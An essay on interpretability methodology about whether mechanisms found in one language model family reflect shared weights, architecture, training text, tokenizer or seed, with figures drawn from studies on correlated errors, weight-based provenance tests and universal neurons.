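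Agreement on wrong answers offers a rough substitute. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, against 33% for random choice, and 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, against 13%. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more.

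If we rescale these figures so that chance is 0 and full agreement is 1, they come to about 0.40 and 0.34. It would be a mistake to put those numbers into the formula, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would often pick the same one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, regardless of who developed the models. This is consistent with both there being few good solutions and training text becoming more similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also examines why models' mistakes are becoming more similar.

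Llama 3.1 70B and the Llama 3.2 model built on it chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

### Detecting ancestry from the weights

Inheritance is the easiest of the four explanations to check. Like attention heads within a layer, the hidden units of an MLP layer have no natural order. Two models that start from different random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, while a fine-tuned copy keeps the order of the original. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then test whether matched units tend to have the same index.

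One test for shared ancestry identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with Llama 2's architecture. It still worked on a descendant that had trained on another 750 billion tokens. A second version aligns the models' units first, so it can compare different architectures. It detected layers that Mistral-7B shares with StripedHyena-7B, which has a different architecture.

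Thakur and Khoury compare only the remainder $E$ from their formula, because the diagonal part is common to all such networks. Unrelated GPT-2-style models had a similarity of 0.027 with the diagonal included, and removing it reduced this to 0.0015. They note that when unrelated models serve as a baseline, the effective sample size depends on the number of independent roots rather than the number of comparisons. The same rule suits replication, so finding retrieval heads in both a chat model and its base model counts only once.

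Both tests look for inherited weights, although Zhu and colleagues also compare activations. Both treat a student model trained from random weights on a teacher's outputs as independent, even though it may well have picked up the teacher's behavior. Other tests use outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model's outputs match those of a suspected parent more often than unrelated models' outputs do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the suspected parent's training documents, so at least part of that order must be disclosed.

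### How much changes when only the seed changes

Knowing how much separate training runs of the same model differ helps us judge whether a difference between Llama and Qwen has a specific cause. Two studies measured this for individual MLP neurons, using five GPT-2 models from Stanford that differ only in random seed.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With this many candidates, some would correlate fairly well by luck, so they subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing together the other model's neurons:

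$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{\,m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

$M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixed one. A neuron counted as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search at three points in training.

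| Study | Model | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 4.2% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 1.3% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 1.3% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 25% of the way through training | 4.7% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 75% of the way through training | 5.7% |

The two studies' figures for GPT-2 small aren't directly comparable, because Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's score over four other models, while Nandan and colleagues score each pair of models separately. The choice of threshold matters more than this difference in scoring. At the last of the three points, 11.3% of neurons pass a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.4% pass 0.6.

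The neurons that recur tend to have a clear meaning. Some respond to a particular letter, some to a preceding comma, and one to medical text. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the universal neurons changes the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others. This is hard to believe as stated, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons.

A researcher who fails to find a particular GPT-2 neuron in Qwen has therefore learned very little, because the neuron would probably also be missing from a GPT-2 trained with a different random seed. Larger units replicate more reliably. Tigges and colleagues found that the same kinds of attention head performed the name task across Pythia sizes and throughout training, although the individual heads changed.

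Few families have a seed baseline. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides one for the smaller Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Large models have almost no such baselines, and small models may be a poor guide to them. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) finds that predictions become similar across seeds faster in larger models, and that this similarity doesn't rise steadily over training.

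### Changing one ingredient at a time

Retraining a model with a new random seed keeps the text, architecture and tokenizer the same, so it can rule out only inherited weights as the explanation for a shared mechanism. Testing any of the other explanations requires changing the factor in question.

| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | text, architecture, tokenizer | inherited weights |
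| Architecture | text, tokenizer | shared architecture |
| Text | architecture, tokenizer | shared text |
| Tokenizer | text, architecture | shared tokenizer |

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), the best-known comparison of architectures, compares Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, a recurrent model. Both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. Their individual neurons showed almost no match, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a larger number of more interpretable features. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature that was active on the same tokens.

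| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| itself, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

Switching architecture from Pythia to Mamba lowers feature similarity by only 0.02 more than switching seeds does. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gives twice as many features from which to choose the best match. The strongest matches are also mostly features that respond to a single token, and models that share a tokenizer have the same tokens. The match might be much weaker with different tokenizers.

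Mamba also has an induction circuit with the same outline as a transformer's, but it often writes a token's information into its state one position late. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformers, close to the figures above, but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and finds that just 5% of features transfer. Two features can be active on the same text and still do different jobs, so the matches in *Towards Universality* are stronger evidence that similar features exist in both architectures than that those features play the same causal role.

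Untrained models are another useful control, since anything they share can't come from the text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models from eight families using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models treat the same inputs as similar. Untrained models scored 0.864 with each other and trained ones only 0.612. On this measure, much of the similarity between families evidently comes from architecture. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* uses a different measure and finds almost no similarity between untrained models. Researchers therefore need to run this control for each measure they use.

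Such scores are also only weak evidence of shared mechanisms. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.53 between 16 models for the distances between all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest sentences. Two models can both place a recipe far from a contract yet differ in which two contracts they place closest together. An untrained model can have a high CKA but can't pick the right name in the milk sentence, so this objection applies much less to a mechanism with a tested causal role.

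Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared training text in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small GPT-style models on Shakespeare or on children's stories and varied how much of the text both models saw. More overlap made the models' representations more similar, even on Wikipedia text that neither had trained on. In a separate experiment with image classifiers, they kept the images identical and changed which properties the two models had to name. Greater overlap between the tasks also made the models more alike.

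So shared data and a shared task both matter. But the language experiment varies only whether two models share documents, not the kind of text, since models with no documents in common are still both trained on Shakespeare. It also measures overall similarity rather than whether the models share a particular mechanism. The closest comparable test of a particular mechanism is still the work on altered number data, where scrambling the numbers left the Fourier spikes in place but made the digits unreadable.

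Nobody seems to have done the tokenizer comparison on ordinary text. The studies that changed how numbers split into tokens trained their models only on arithmetic. Training two 160-million-parameter models on the Pile, one with Pythia's tokenizer and one with Llama 3's, would take fairly little compute and would show directly whether features, name movers or copy suppression heads depend on where the tokenizer splits words.

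### What a match between related models can still show

Replication across model families can be substantial evidence even if no two families are fully independent. Each rival explanation requires the models to share a particular feature, and it fails if they don't. Binding IDs appear in both LLaMA and Pythia, which have different developers, different tokenizers and only partly the same training text. The tokenizer and the developer's recipe are therefore poor explanations for binding IDs, although shared text and the basic transformer design remain possible. Testing a third family trained mostly on Chinese text, or one with a recurrent architecture, would narrow the remaining explanations further.

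This kind of elimination can go wrong when a mechanism has more than one sufficient cause. Fu and colleagues found that models can learn readable digits either from ordinary text or from long addition problems alone. A researcher who removed one of these sources might find the digits still readable and wrongly conclude that the source never mattered.

When two models share training data, a tokenizer or ancestry, agreement between them is less informative, but a difference is more informative because it has fewer possible causes. OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B share a developer and a training collection, yet in Xu's tests ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy on the name task only in OLMo. What the two models share therefore doesn't fully determine how much the task depends on those heads. The same difference between Llama and Qwen could have many causes, but here there are only a few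 candidates, such as the mixture of experts and the random seed.

It therefore makes sense to test a mechanism in the least similar models available when the question is how general it is, but a pair of models that differs in one respect is far more useful for finding out what produces it. Two seeds of each model in the pair would show whether the difference between them is larger than chance variation.
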